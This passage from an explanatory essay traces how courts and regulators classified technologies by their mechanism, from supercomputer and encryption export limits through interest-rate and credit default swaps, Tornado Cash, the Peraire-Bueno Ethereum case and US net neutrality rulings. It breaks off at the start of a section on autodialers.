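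President Clinton had already approved raising the 2,000 level to 6,500, but a 1997 statute delayed the change until 180 days after he reported it to Congress (Federal Register, 1999). An Associated Press article quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) said Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until the change took effect in January.

Apple used the delay to promote the G4. Its television advertisement, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, said the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time. The G4 was legally a civilian product with possible military uses, which is a different category. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999), which reported that the computer was missing from a Hong Kong launch, also misdescribed the rule. It gave the limit as one billion calculations per second, but the rule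 used the weighted MTOPS figure.

The G4's rating depended heavily on its short 32-bit operations, without which it would have scored about 788 MTOPS, well below the threshold. Such operations have some military uses, but a machine's speed at them is a poor guide to whether it can run the large scientific simulations that worried officials. This comes close to a misclassification by formula, because officials relied on an incomplete description of what the processor could do, and one better suited to the rule's purpose would have changed the result.

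### Raising the limit

The limits for Tier 3 countries, given in MTOPS in the table, rose quickly. The military limits announced in July 1999 and February 2000 took effect about six months later.

| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
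| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

An October 2000 notice in the Federal Register (2000) dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers. Presidents revised the limits seven times from 1993 to January 2002, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) calculates that the limits rose nearly a thousandfold.

The limits rose mainly because fast chips had become mass-market products. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, desktops with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, and Intel expected to sell chips capable of over 5,000 the following year. The White House chief of staff, John Podesta, wanted the limits to reflect how impractical it was to control chips sold by the hundred thousand each month. The Defense Department refused to let the limits rise automatically.

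GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase rested on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers were uncontrollable. It also found that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. At a May 2000 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), GAO's Harold Johnson said officials had never explained which security interest they were protecting at each level of performance, and had set limits by the chips that manufacturers expected to sell.

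These forecasts could be wrong. The government justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would offer servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors in early 2002. By May only Unisys was making one. GAO also learned that computers at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The limit was still measured in MTOPS, but it was now based largely on what officials thought they could control rather than on military usefulness.

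### Many ordinary machines

The note about networks became a serious gap as people learned to link cheap computers into clusters. In its 2000 report, GAO called the whole system ineffective for this reason. People had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit on a single machine was 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. One of the clusters pictured in the report was in India, a Tier 3 country.

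However, multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers in a cluster overstates what they can do together, because the machines take time to divide up the work and exchange results. Some problems cannot be divided at all. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters also took a lot of skilled labour to run.

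Government agencies disagreed about how much this mattered. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that clusters did not match a stand-alone machine, but the State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. GAO stressed in 2000 how easily countries could get around the limit, but in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let them buy machines they had struggled to build. Both of GAO's points can be true, because a control that a determined buyer can evade may still slow that buyer down and cost them money.

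Even a single computer could become more powerful after export. A company could ship a machine with four processor slots but only one processor, and the buyer could fill the other slots later. Some experts told GAO that officials should rate such a machine by its performance with every slot filled. That rating would account for the empty slots, but not for a buyer who linked several computers together or installed chips released later.

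### The 2006 formula

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP failed to separate cheap, widely available systems from the specialised machines that mattered most for national security. CTP counted the short operations by then common in ordinary chips, and it arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers at once.

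APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a true vector processor and by 0.3 if it isn't, then adds the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion adjusted operations per second, and the new limit was 0.75 WT. An ordinary machine reached it at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The G4's graphics unit did not qualify as a vector processor under the new definition, so its rating would have been:

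2 × 450 million × 0.3 = 270 million operations per second, or 0.00027 WT

The Bureau called the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation" of how the two kinds of machine compared in practice. Exporters still did not have to add together the performance of networked computers, but the Bureau considered clusters when it set the limit, citing Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The new formula suited the simulations of its day. AI chips later relied on lower-precision calculations, which the formula did not count, and the US government wrote separate limits for those chips.

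### Was a crude limit good enough?

A manufacturer could calculate CTP from a chip's specifications, without testing the computer or knowing the buyer's plans. The measure also did not need to be exact, because an error of a factor of two matters little when supercomputers are a hundred times faster than office machines. The experts who met in 1997 thought CTP still worked for a single processor, but they advised the government to review any such measure every two years.

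The alternatives also had problems. Counting processors required a definition of a processor, and engineers did not agree on one. A standard speed test would measure real performance, but the score changes with the operating system, and designers could build machines to get around the test. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe a problem with every measure of speed: the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion accurately requires secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer.

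The defence is therefore convincing for the early 1990s, when supercomputers were far faster than other computers, but weaker by 1999, when a desktop could exceed the limit. There is also little evidence of how much the limits restricted anyone. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. Licences set conditions on where the buyer kept the computer and what it was used for, but more than 700 of the checks due in China had not taken place by early 2002.

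CTP was slow to update because it was written into law. Raising the limit required a report to Congress and a waiting period, originally 180 days. Replacing the measure was harder, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that doing so would require a change in the statute. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions. Experts had suggested alternatives since 1999. The government finished its technical assessment in 2004, proposed the new limit to the 40-country Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls in April 2005, won agreement that December, and reported to Congress in February 2006. By then GAO had been calling the measure outdated for more than five years.

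### Forty bits and fifty-six

The other proxy was key length. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the key is a string of bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so adding one bit doubles the number of possible keys. Forty bits give about 1.1 trillion keys, and 56 bits give about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many. An attacker who tries keys one by one will, on average, find the right one halfway through.

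From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. From the end of 1996, they could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the US government to recover the keys. The government set the limit low so that its intelligence agencies could break the encryption in exported products and read foreign messages, not because it misunderstood how encryption works.

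The company RSA Data Security set public contests to show how breakable they were.

| Solved | Key length | Who found the key | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, with about 250 computers | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers with thousands of computers on the internet | 140 days from the start of the contest |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | A larger group of volunteers | 39 days |
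| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, with a purpose-built machine | 56 hours |

A 56-bit search required 65,536 times as much work, so it would have taken Goldberg's computers about 26 years. The volunteers finished in months because a key search is easy to share. Each computer tries its own batch of keys without exchanging results with the others, so the usual weakness of clusters doesn't matter. The networked machines that the CTP formula left out were very good at one of the tasks that the computer limits were supposed to hinder.

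The machine built in 1998 cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys per second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. In September 1998 the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a review.

Key length is an incomplete measure of security because it sets only an upper limit on how hard a cipher is to break. A badly designed cipher can be much easier to break. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about as many possible keys as an 88-bit system, yet people solve these ciphers by hand by looking for the most common letters.

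### The book and the disk

Officials had to decide what counted as an encryption product, and key length did not help them do so. In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained pages of encryption source code. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article", on the same list as tanks and radar systems.

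The government treated the disk differently from the book because a computer can read a disk directly, whereas somebody has to type or scan a book's pages. Karn conceded that the book took more time and effort, but objected that the information was identical and that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. The disk also could not encrypt anything until a user wrote some further instructions, converted the whole program into object code and typed a command.

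In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification itself. The constitutional claim required only a rational link between the rule and its purpose, and the extra effort provided one. He refused to examine whether controlling the disk did any good when the code was already abroad, because he considered that a foreign policy decision for the president.

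This was not a misclassification, since everyone agreed on how the disk worked and the book was less convenient. But the government never said how much inconvenience was enough. Needing a typist and a scanner is not much of an obstacle under the test of time, skill and equipment in *VanDerStok*, the gun-kit case. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its source code in books and shipped them to Europe. Volunteers there took more than 1,000 hours to scan the pages and release a working version, so printing the code delayed the program's spread but did not prevent it.

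In 1994 the State Department controlled the version for machines but not the version for people. This distinction also reversed the piano-roll rule, which had covered only records that people could read.

### Is source code speech?

Karn had also argued that the First Amendment protected his disk as speech. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that it protected at least the code together with its comments, but he upheld the rule because the government was not objecting to any idea the code expressed. In a footnote he described source code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". This description is incomplete, because programmers also write source code for other programmers to read.

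Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, did better in court in California. As a graduate student he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export it. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code is speech even if its purpose is to make a machine do something. She compared it to music on a piano roll, which is protected even though it directs an instrument instead of a musician. That December she ruled the licensing system unconstitutional. As Patel recounts in her next opinion, President Clinton had just moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. He won again in 1997, and a divided appeals court agreed with him in May 1999, but the court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

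Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but needed a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998 because he considered encryption code "inherently functional". The appeals court reversed him in April 2000, reasoning that programmers use source code to communicate just as musicians use scores, even though most people can read neither.

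Junger still had not won the right to export his programs. The appeals court accepted that code both expresses ideas and operates machines, and that national security could justify restricting the second function. Describing source code correctly settled whether the First Amendment applied, but neither case settled how much the government could restrict. The January 2000 rules let people post publicly available encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it, and the appeals court sent Junger's case back to be reconsidered under those rules.

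## 1991–2026: Swaps, credit default swaps and smart contracts

The mechanism of a financial contract is a schedule of payments that depend on future events. Two people can sign identical contracts for opposite reasons, so courts and regulators have had to decide whether to classify a contract by its terms alone or also by what the buyer owns and owes.

### Hammersmith's interest rate swaps

In an interest rate swap, two parties agree to pay each other interest on an imaginary loan, one at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that follows the market. The amount of the loan, called the notional principal, never changes hands. Whoever owes more interest pays the difference.

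Suppose a council has borrowed £10 million at the market rate and worries that rates will rise. It signs a swap with a bank under which it pays 10 per cent and receives the market rate on a notional principal of £10 million. The table gives the payments for one year. The last column is for a council that signs the same swap but has no loan.

| Market rate | Interest on the loan | Swap payment | Total cost with the loan | Result without a loan |
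|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | £800,000 | Council pays £200,000 | £1,000,000 | Loses £200,000 |
| 12% | £1,200,000 | Council receives £200,000 | £1,000,000 | Gains £200,000 |

The swap has removed interest-rate risk for the council with the loan, which now pays £1 million whatever happens to rates, but has created that risk for the council without a loan.

Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council, used swaps for far more than protecting its own debts. By March 1989 it had made 592 swap deals on a total notional principal of about £6 billion, although it had borrowed only about £390 million. Many of the deals paid off only if interest rates fell, but British rates doubled between May 1988 and October 1989. The council's auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the deals unlawful.

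The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991) that councils had no power to make swaps. A council has only the powers that Parliament gives it, and no statute mentioned swaps. The Local Government Act 1972 did let councils do things incidental to their functions. According to a case summary from the barristers at Maitland Chambers, *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*, the banks argued that this covered any swap meant to replace or reshape the interest on an existing debt. The Lords disagreed because a schedule to the same Act regulated council borrowing in detail and was inconsistent with an implied power to make swaps.

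The ruling covered every council swap, whatever its purpose. Press and industry estimates at the time suggested that about 130 councils had made swaps and that the banks stood to lose about £600 million. In a written answer on the day of the judgment (Hansard, 1991), the government said that the legal protection for people who lend to councils had not been at issue. Under that protection, a lender does not have to check whether a council has the power to borrow, but banks that had made swaps could not rely on it because a swap is not a loan.

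Critics objected that the Lords had treated hedging, which offsets an existing risk, like speculation. The Court of Appeal had separated the two and would have allowed some hedging. Lord Templeman, who gave the main speech in the Lords, thought that even a hedging swap was a gamble, because its success depended on a correct forecast of interest rates. He was right that the first council in the table would have saved £200,000 without the swap if rates had fallen to 8 per cent. But his description leaves out the usual reason for buying such a swap, which is that it made the council's costs predictable.

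This account of the mechanism was incomplete, but a fuller one would probably not have changed the result. The Lords knew about the distinction, because the banks had argued it and the Court of Appeal had adopted it, but their reading of the borrowing rules did not depend on it. A blanket rule was also easier to apply. The text of a swap does not show whether the council has a matching loan, so a court that allowed only hedges would have had to examine the council's debts and intentions for each deal.

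In some swaps, the bank also paid the council a lump sum at the start in return for larger payments later. The House of Lords explained in a 1996 judgment, reproduced by Trans-Lex, that this was in effect borrowing, and that it attracted councils because it avoided the legal limits on their finances. In June 1987, for example, a German bank paid Islington council £2.5 million in this way. After *Hazell* made the contract void, the bank had to sue for the £1,145,525.93 that the council had not yet paid back. A review of Birks and Rose's *Lessons of the Swaps Litigation* (2000) notes that disputes over council swaps reached the House of Lords four times.

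### Is protection against default insurance?

In a credit default swap, a "protection buyer" makes regular payments, much like insurance premiums, to a "protection seller". The seller promises to pay the buyer if a named company defaults or suffers some other agreed credit event (Mondaq, *New York Insurance Department Announces Change In Regulation Of Credit Default Swaps*, 2008).

Suppose an investor owns bonds on which a company owes $10 million. She buys five years of protection at 1 per cent a year, or $100,000. If the company stays healthy, she pays $500,000 in total and receives nothing. If it defaults after two years and the bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the payments are:

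Paid by the buyer: 2 × $100,000 = $200,000

Paid by the seller: $10 million − $4 million = $6 million

The $6 million covers the investor's loss on her bonds. Suppose somebody who owns none of the bonds buys the same contract, which traders then call a "naked" swap. He also pays $200,000 and receives $6 million, but he has no loss to cover, so he makes a profit of $5.8 million.

The naked buyer matters to the legal question because an insurance contract normally protects an interest of the person who buys it. A homeowner can insure her house against fire, but a stranger cannot. In 1997 Robin Potts, an English barrister, advised the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body, that credit default swaps were not insurance, because the seller has to pay whether or not the buyer has lost anything or was ever exposed to a loss.

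New York's Insurance Department took a similar view in an opinion of 16 June 2000. Eric Dinallo, who later ran the department, pointed out that it had been asked only about swaps that paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss. Companies nevertheless treated the opinion as covering the whole market.

The department changed its position on 22 September 2008, six days after the US government rescued the insurance group AIG. From January 2009, it would treat "covered" swaps, whose buyer has a material interest in the underlying debt, as insurance that only licensed financial guaranty insurers could issue in New York, according to Simpson Thacher's *New York State to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps as Insurance* (2008). Naked swaps would remain outside insurance law. Dinallo told a Senate committee that a naked swap was "a directional bet on a company's credit worthiness", according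 to the blog post *New York Will Regulate Credit Default Swaps* (2008).

The new rule made the distinction that the House of Lords had refused to make in *Hazell*, so it had the problem they had avoided. The investor and the naked buyer sign the same document, but only the investor's contract would have been insurance, so a seller would have had to find out what each buyer owned or expected to own. The rule would also have regulated hedges but not bets, although a seller owes $6 million on either.

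New York never applied the plan. In November 2008 Dinallo told a House committee that he was delaying it indefinitely, as Davis Polk's *New York Revises its Plan to Regulate Credit Default Swaps* (2008) reported. He did so because federal officials were making progress on rules for the whole market. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then gave two federal agencies power over swaps and barred the states from regulating them as insurance.

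### Correct in law, harmful in effect

Potts and the New York officials described the contracts accurately. Insurance contracts normally require the buyer to prove a loss, but a standard credit default swap does not. Their answer was therefore legally sound, or at least easy to defend.

Insurance law requires the buyer to have something to lose, which discourages gambling and arson. It also requires insurers to hold enough money to pay claims, and the reason for that applies just as much when the buyer is gambling. Once officials had decided that swaps were not insurance, neither requirement applied to them, and Congress largely exempted swaps from other financial regulation in December 2000.

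AIG's financial products unit later sold protection on more than $500 billion of assets. Its contracts on mortgage-backed securities caused a large part of its troubles, according to Insurance Journal's *New York to Begin Regulating Part of Credit Default Swap Market* (2008). As those securities lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, buyers demanded billions of dollars in collateral. AIG could not raise the money, and the government lent it $85 billion.

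Calling the swaps insurance might not have prevented this. Licensed bond insurers also guaranteed mortgage securities and suffered heavy losses, so New York's September 2008 letter strictly limited such guarantees. AIG's unit did much of its business from London, where New York's insurance law might not have reached it. The classification left a gap in the rules, but a better rule on reserves could have filled it without changing the meaning of "insurance". Congress took roughly that approach in 2010.

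### How Tornado Cash works

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Despite its name, it isn't necessarily a legal contract. It runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, everyone can see which account pays which, so anyone who learns that an account is yours can trace your payments.

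Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, hides this connection by pooling identical deposits. In its pool for deposits of 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The user's software picks a long random secret and computes a "fingerprint" of it. Anybody with the secret can compute the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the secret.
2. The user sends the smart contract exactly 1 ether together with the fingerprint. The contract adds the fingerprint to a public list and holds the ether with everyone else's.
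3. Later, the software produces a *zero-knowledge proof*. This proves that the user knows the secret behind one of the fingerprints on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The user submits the proof, a one-time code derived from the secret, and the address of a new account.
5. The contract checks the proof and makes sure that nobody has used the code before. It then pays 1 ether to the new account.

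If a hundred people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer can see all the deposits and a withdrawal but cannot tell from the ledger which deposit the money came from. No employee approves the payment. The developers originally kept the power to change the contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave it up for the main pools, which made those contracts *immutable*.

### Can the government block something that nobody owns?

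In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer use it legally. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued, and a trial judge ruled against them in 2023.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled unanimously for the users. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be capable of being owned and that owners can normally exclude other people, but that nobody can exclude anyone from an immutable smart contract. The Treasury's regulations defined property more broadly, to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court answered that a person could still own or have rights in everything on the Treasury's list, as the Yale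 Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explains.

The opinion makes a small technical mistake about the "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than a thousand volunteers jointly generated the random numbers behind the zero-knowledge proofs, so that nobody could forge a proof as long as one volunteer was honest. In a passage reproduced by the technology writer Molly White, the court said the ceremony was meant to remove everyone's ability to change the code. The developers gave up control of the contracts in a separate step afterwards. Correcting the mistake would not have changed the decision, because the contracts were immutable by the time of the sanctions.

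The court's practical argument is more doubtful. It noted that the sanctions did not stop North Koreans from withdrawing their money, since the contracts kept running. But mixing works better when many people use the same pool, so sanctions that keep law-abiding Americans away make the pool less useful to criminals, even though the code hasn't changed.

Willett's reading of "property" is still reasonable, and nobody disputed how the contracts worked. The ruling is also narrow, since it applies to the program and the ether held in the pools is still property. A commentary in Bloomberg Law, *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, warns that contracts their developers can upgrade may still be open to sanctions. This gives developers a reason to give up control of their contracts, which would leave them unable to stop a thief from using what they built.

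The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. The next month the trial court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the department from enforcing it.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The decision left prosecutors largely free to pursue the people behind such services, as Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* points out. Prosecutors had already charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

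Storm argued that he could not have transmitted anyone's money because he never controlled it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case in September 2024, holding that the statute did not require control over the funds. This resembles a functional test because it depends on whether the business moves money for the public. Prosecutors also pointed to parts of the service that the developers ran, including the website most people used to reach the pools, and claiming that the pools are immutable does not answer a charge about the website.

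In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of the licensing conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges. He asked Failla to overturn the conviction, and prosecutors asked to retry him on the undecided charges. In early 2026, DL News' *Court dispatch* reported that his request for acquittal was still pending, with a hearing due in April.

A federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated an older mixing service, Bitcoin Fog. Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' coins, so the case is not a close match for Storm's. The appeal also depended on where the trial should have been held and how reliable the forensic evidence was, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

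### The brothers who tricked the trading bots

Jurors in another New York courtroom had to decide whether Anton and James Peraire-Bueno had committed fraud by changing the order of transactions on Ethereum. In April 2023, the two programmers made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of automated traders called sandwich bots.

A sandwich bot looks for a customer who is about to buy a token. It buys first, lets the customer's purchase push the price up, and then sells. If the bot buys at $1.00 and the customer's purchase raises the price to $1.10, the bot can make up to 10 cents on each token, and the customer pays more than he otherwise would have. This works only if the three trades happen in that order.

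Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. A computer called a *validator* proposes each block, but most validators let specialist *builders* choose and order the transactions through open-source software called MEV-Boost. A dishonest validator could take the profitable trades from a builder's block. To prevent this, a go-between called a *relay* shows the validator only a header, which summarises the block, and releases the contents once the validator has signed the header. The network fines a validator that signs two competing blocks.

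The brothers' scheme exploited this exchange:

1. They set up more than a dozen validators and waited for Ethereum to select one to propose a block.
2. They sent eight bait transactions, which looked like orders to buy thinly traded tokens. The bots placed their own purchases in front of these orders, planning to sell straight afterwards.
3. The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents.
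4. The brothers put together a different block. It kept the bots' purchases, but the brothers now sold tokens to the bots instead of buying them.

The bots were left with tokens they could hardly resell. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of a token called Shiba Inu.

Prosecutors called the case the first of its kind when they announced it in May 2024, in a statement that the tax authority published under the title *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain* (2024). They charged the brothers mainly with wire fraud, which requires a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it (a "material misrepresentation"). Prosecutors told the jury that the brothers had posed as an "honest validator". The defence replied that a validator is just code and cannot pose as anything.

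### What the jury was asked

Both sides explained the system largely through comparisons. The defence said the scheme was like stealing a base in baseball, which the rules allow. A prosecutor answered that an airline passenger with an overweight bag pays a penalty and does not go to jail, and that this is "not the way rules work in our world". Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*, an opinion piece published during deliberations, asked who was flying the plane in the airline comparison.

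The jury deliberated for three days after a three-week trial and sent the judge eleven notes. In one, jurors reported that some of them had cried and many had not slept. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. One juror said afterwards that the case was "just too complicated". Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* blames the lawyers for never properly explaining how Ethereum works.

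Better explanations might have spared the jurors some distress, but the two sides agreed on most of what had happened and disagreed about whether any of it was a false statement. At a hearing in 2026, the brothers' lawyers told Clarke that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades. She asked whether the network's fine for misbehaving validators operated like a rule, and they called it only a disincentive. The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, said that nearly every step had been designed to deceive the bots. She added that MEV-Boost was meant, according to its published specifications, to stop validators from altering blocks, and that its developers had fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

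On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that her decision depended on what the relay's software did. The zeros in the header were false, but the relay never checked them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and could not be material. She accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

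The zeros did matter in another way. A relay normally sends the signed block to the rest of the network, where it would have competed with the brothers' version. The false zeros in the header made the relay's block invalid, so other computers rejected it and the brothers had time to publish their own. The zeros therefore helped the brothers take the money without persuading the relay of anything. Fraud law is concerned with persuasion, so Clarke's conclusion is a sound reading of the charge, though this is less obvious if the signature itself counts as a promise to publish the signed block.

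Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral", or whether it had broken a law they were not charged under. Prosecutors had not charged them with unauthorised access to a computer, for instance.

She compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited a flaw in a trading service called Mango Markets in 2022. A judge overturned his fraud conviction in 2025, and prosecutors appealed, which they could do because a jury had already found him guilty. The Peraire-Bueno jury never reached a verdict, and under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling the government cannot appeal an acquittal that follows a hung jury. Clarke told the court clerk to close the case.

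## 1996–2026: Internet access, autodialers, streaming and coded identifiers

Like the relay in the Ethereum case, the computers that connect people to the internet do work that users never see. For more than twenty years, US regulators and judges argued about whether two of these hidden functions determine how strictly the government may regulate internet providers.

### Looking up names and storing pages

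The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications from information services. "Telecommunications" means carrying information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". The U.S. Code defines an "information service" as offering a "capability for" activities such as storing, processing or retrieving information via telecommunications. A phone call belongs in the first category and an online newspaper in the second. Companies that sell telecommunications to the public are common carriers, and regulators can require them to treat all customers fairly. Information services face much lighter rules, as Gibson Dunn's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC's "Net Neutrality" Order* (2025) explains.

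An internet provider carries data, but it also handles some information itself. Suppose a subscriber wants to read a page at example.com:

1. Her computer asks a domain-name server, usually one that her provider runs, where to find example.com.
2. The server looks up the name and returns a numerical address, such as 192.0.2.44.
3. Her computer sends a request to that address over the provider's network.
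4. The computer at that address sends back the page.

The first two steps use the domain name system (DNS). *Caching* can shorten the last two, because the provider keeps copies of popular pages on a server near its customers and sends a copy instead of fetching the page again.

DNS and caching both fit the definition of an information service, since DNS retrieves an address and a cache stores a page. But the definition excludes capabilities used to manage or operate a telecommunications system. Telephone companies look up which line a toll-free number leads to, and nobody thinks this turns a phone call into an information service. If DNS and caching resemble that lookup, the exception covers them, and they are no reason to take internet access out of the telecommunications category.

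### Four decisions by the FCC

In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified internet access over cable as an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider in California, wanted the cable companies treated as common carriers so that it could use their lines. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005).

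Justice Thomas reasoned that subscribers cannot reach a website without DNS, so the FCC could reasonably treat the connection and the lookup as one product. He wrote that we say a car dealer offers cars, not that the dealer separately offers engines and chassis. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that bakes pizzas and brings them to your house does offer delivery. He thought DNS was "scarcely more than routing information" and so fell under the exception.

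Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it, so Thomas did not have to decide whose reading was better. The doctrine also left the FCC free to change its reading, and it did so three times.

| FCC order | Classification of internet access | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
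| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit set it aside in 2025 |

Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* points out that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulators, approved two opposite readings of the same statutory words as reasonable. In 2015 and 2024 the FCC wanted to impose "net neutrality" rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for priority. It could do this only if providers were common carriers.

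The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit had to decide for itself how best to read the statute. It held that Internet providers offer "only an 'information service'", as quoted in the Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025). The judges reasoned that providers give subscribers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, even if somebody else created it. On that reading, it hardly matters whether a provider runs its own DNS servers. But a telephone line also lets a caller retrieve a recorded weather forecast, so the court's reasoning needs a further limit to keep telephone service classified as a telecommunications service.

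In *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*, the campaign group Public Knowledge, which had filed a brief for the losing side, called the court's decision to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules a major setback for consumers and competition. The FCC generally has no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress gives it one, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). State net neutrality laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes.

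Most of this was a policy dispute. Both sides knew what DNS does, but they disagreed about what a provider "offers" and how much regulation it needs. From 2015 onwards, the FCC changed its answer whenever the White House changed parties, although DNS worked much the same way throughout.

The technical account went out of date in one respect. By 2018 websites encrypted most of their traffic, and a provider cannot cache (store and reuse) a page that it cannot read. Subscribers could also switch to free DNS servers run by companies such as Google. The D.C. Circuit still relied on DNS and caching in 2019, because the Supreme Court had done so in *Brand X*. Judge Patricia Millett accepted this only because the precedent bound her, and worried that the result was "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service". This comes close to a misclassification, although DNS alone might have supported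 the decision.

### What a phone could be made to do

In the 1980s some telemarketers used machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence. These machines would reach unlisted numbers and hospital rooms, and sequential dialling could tie up every line of a business with consecutive numbers. In 1991 Congress restricted calls from any "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Someone who uses one to call a mobile phone without consent can owe $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation is deliberate.

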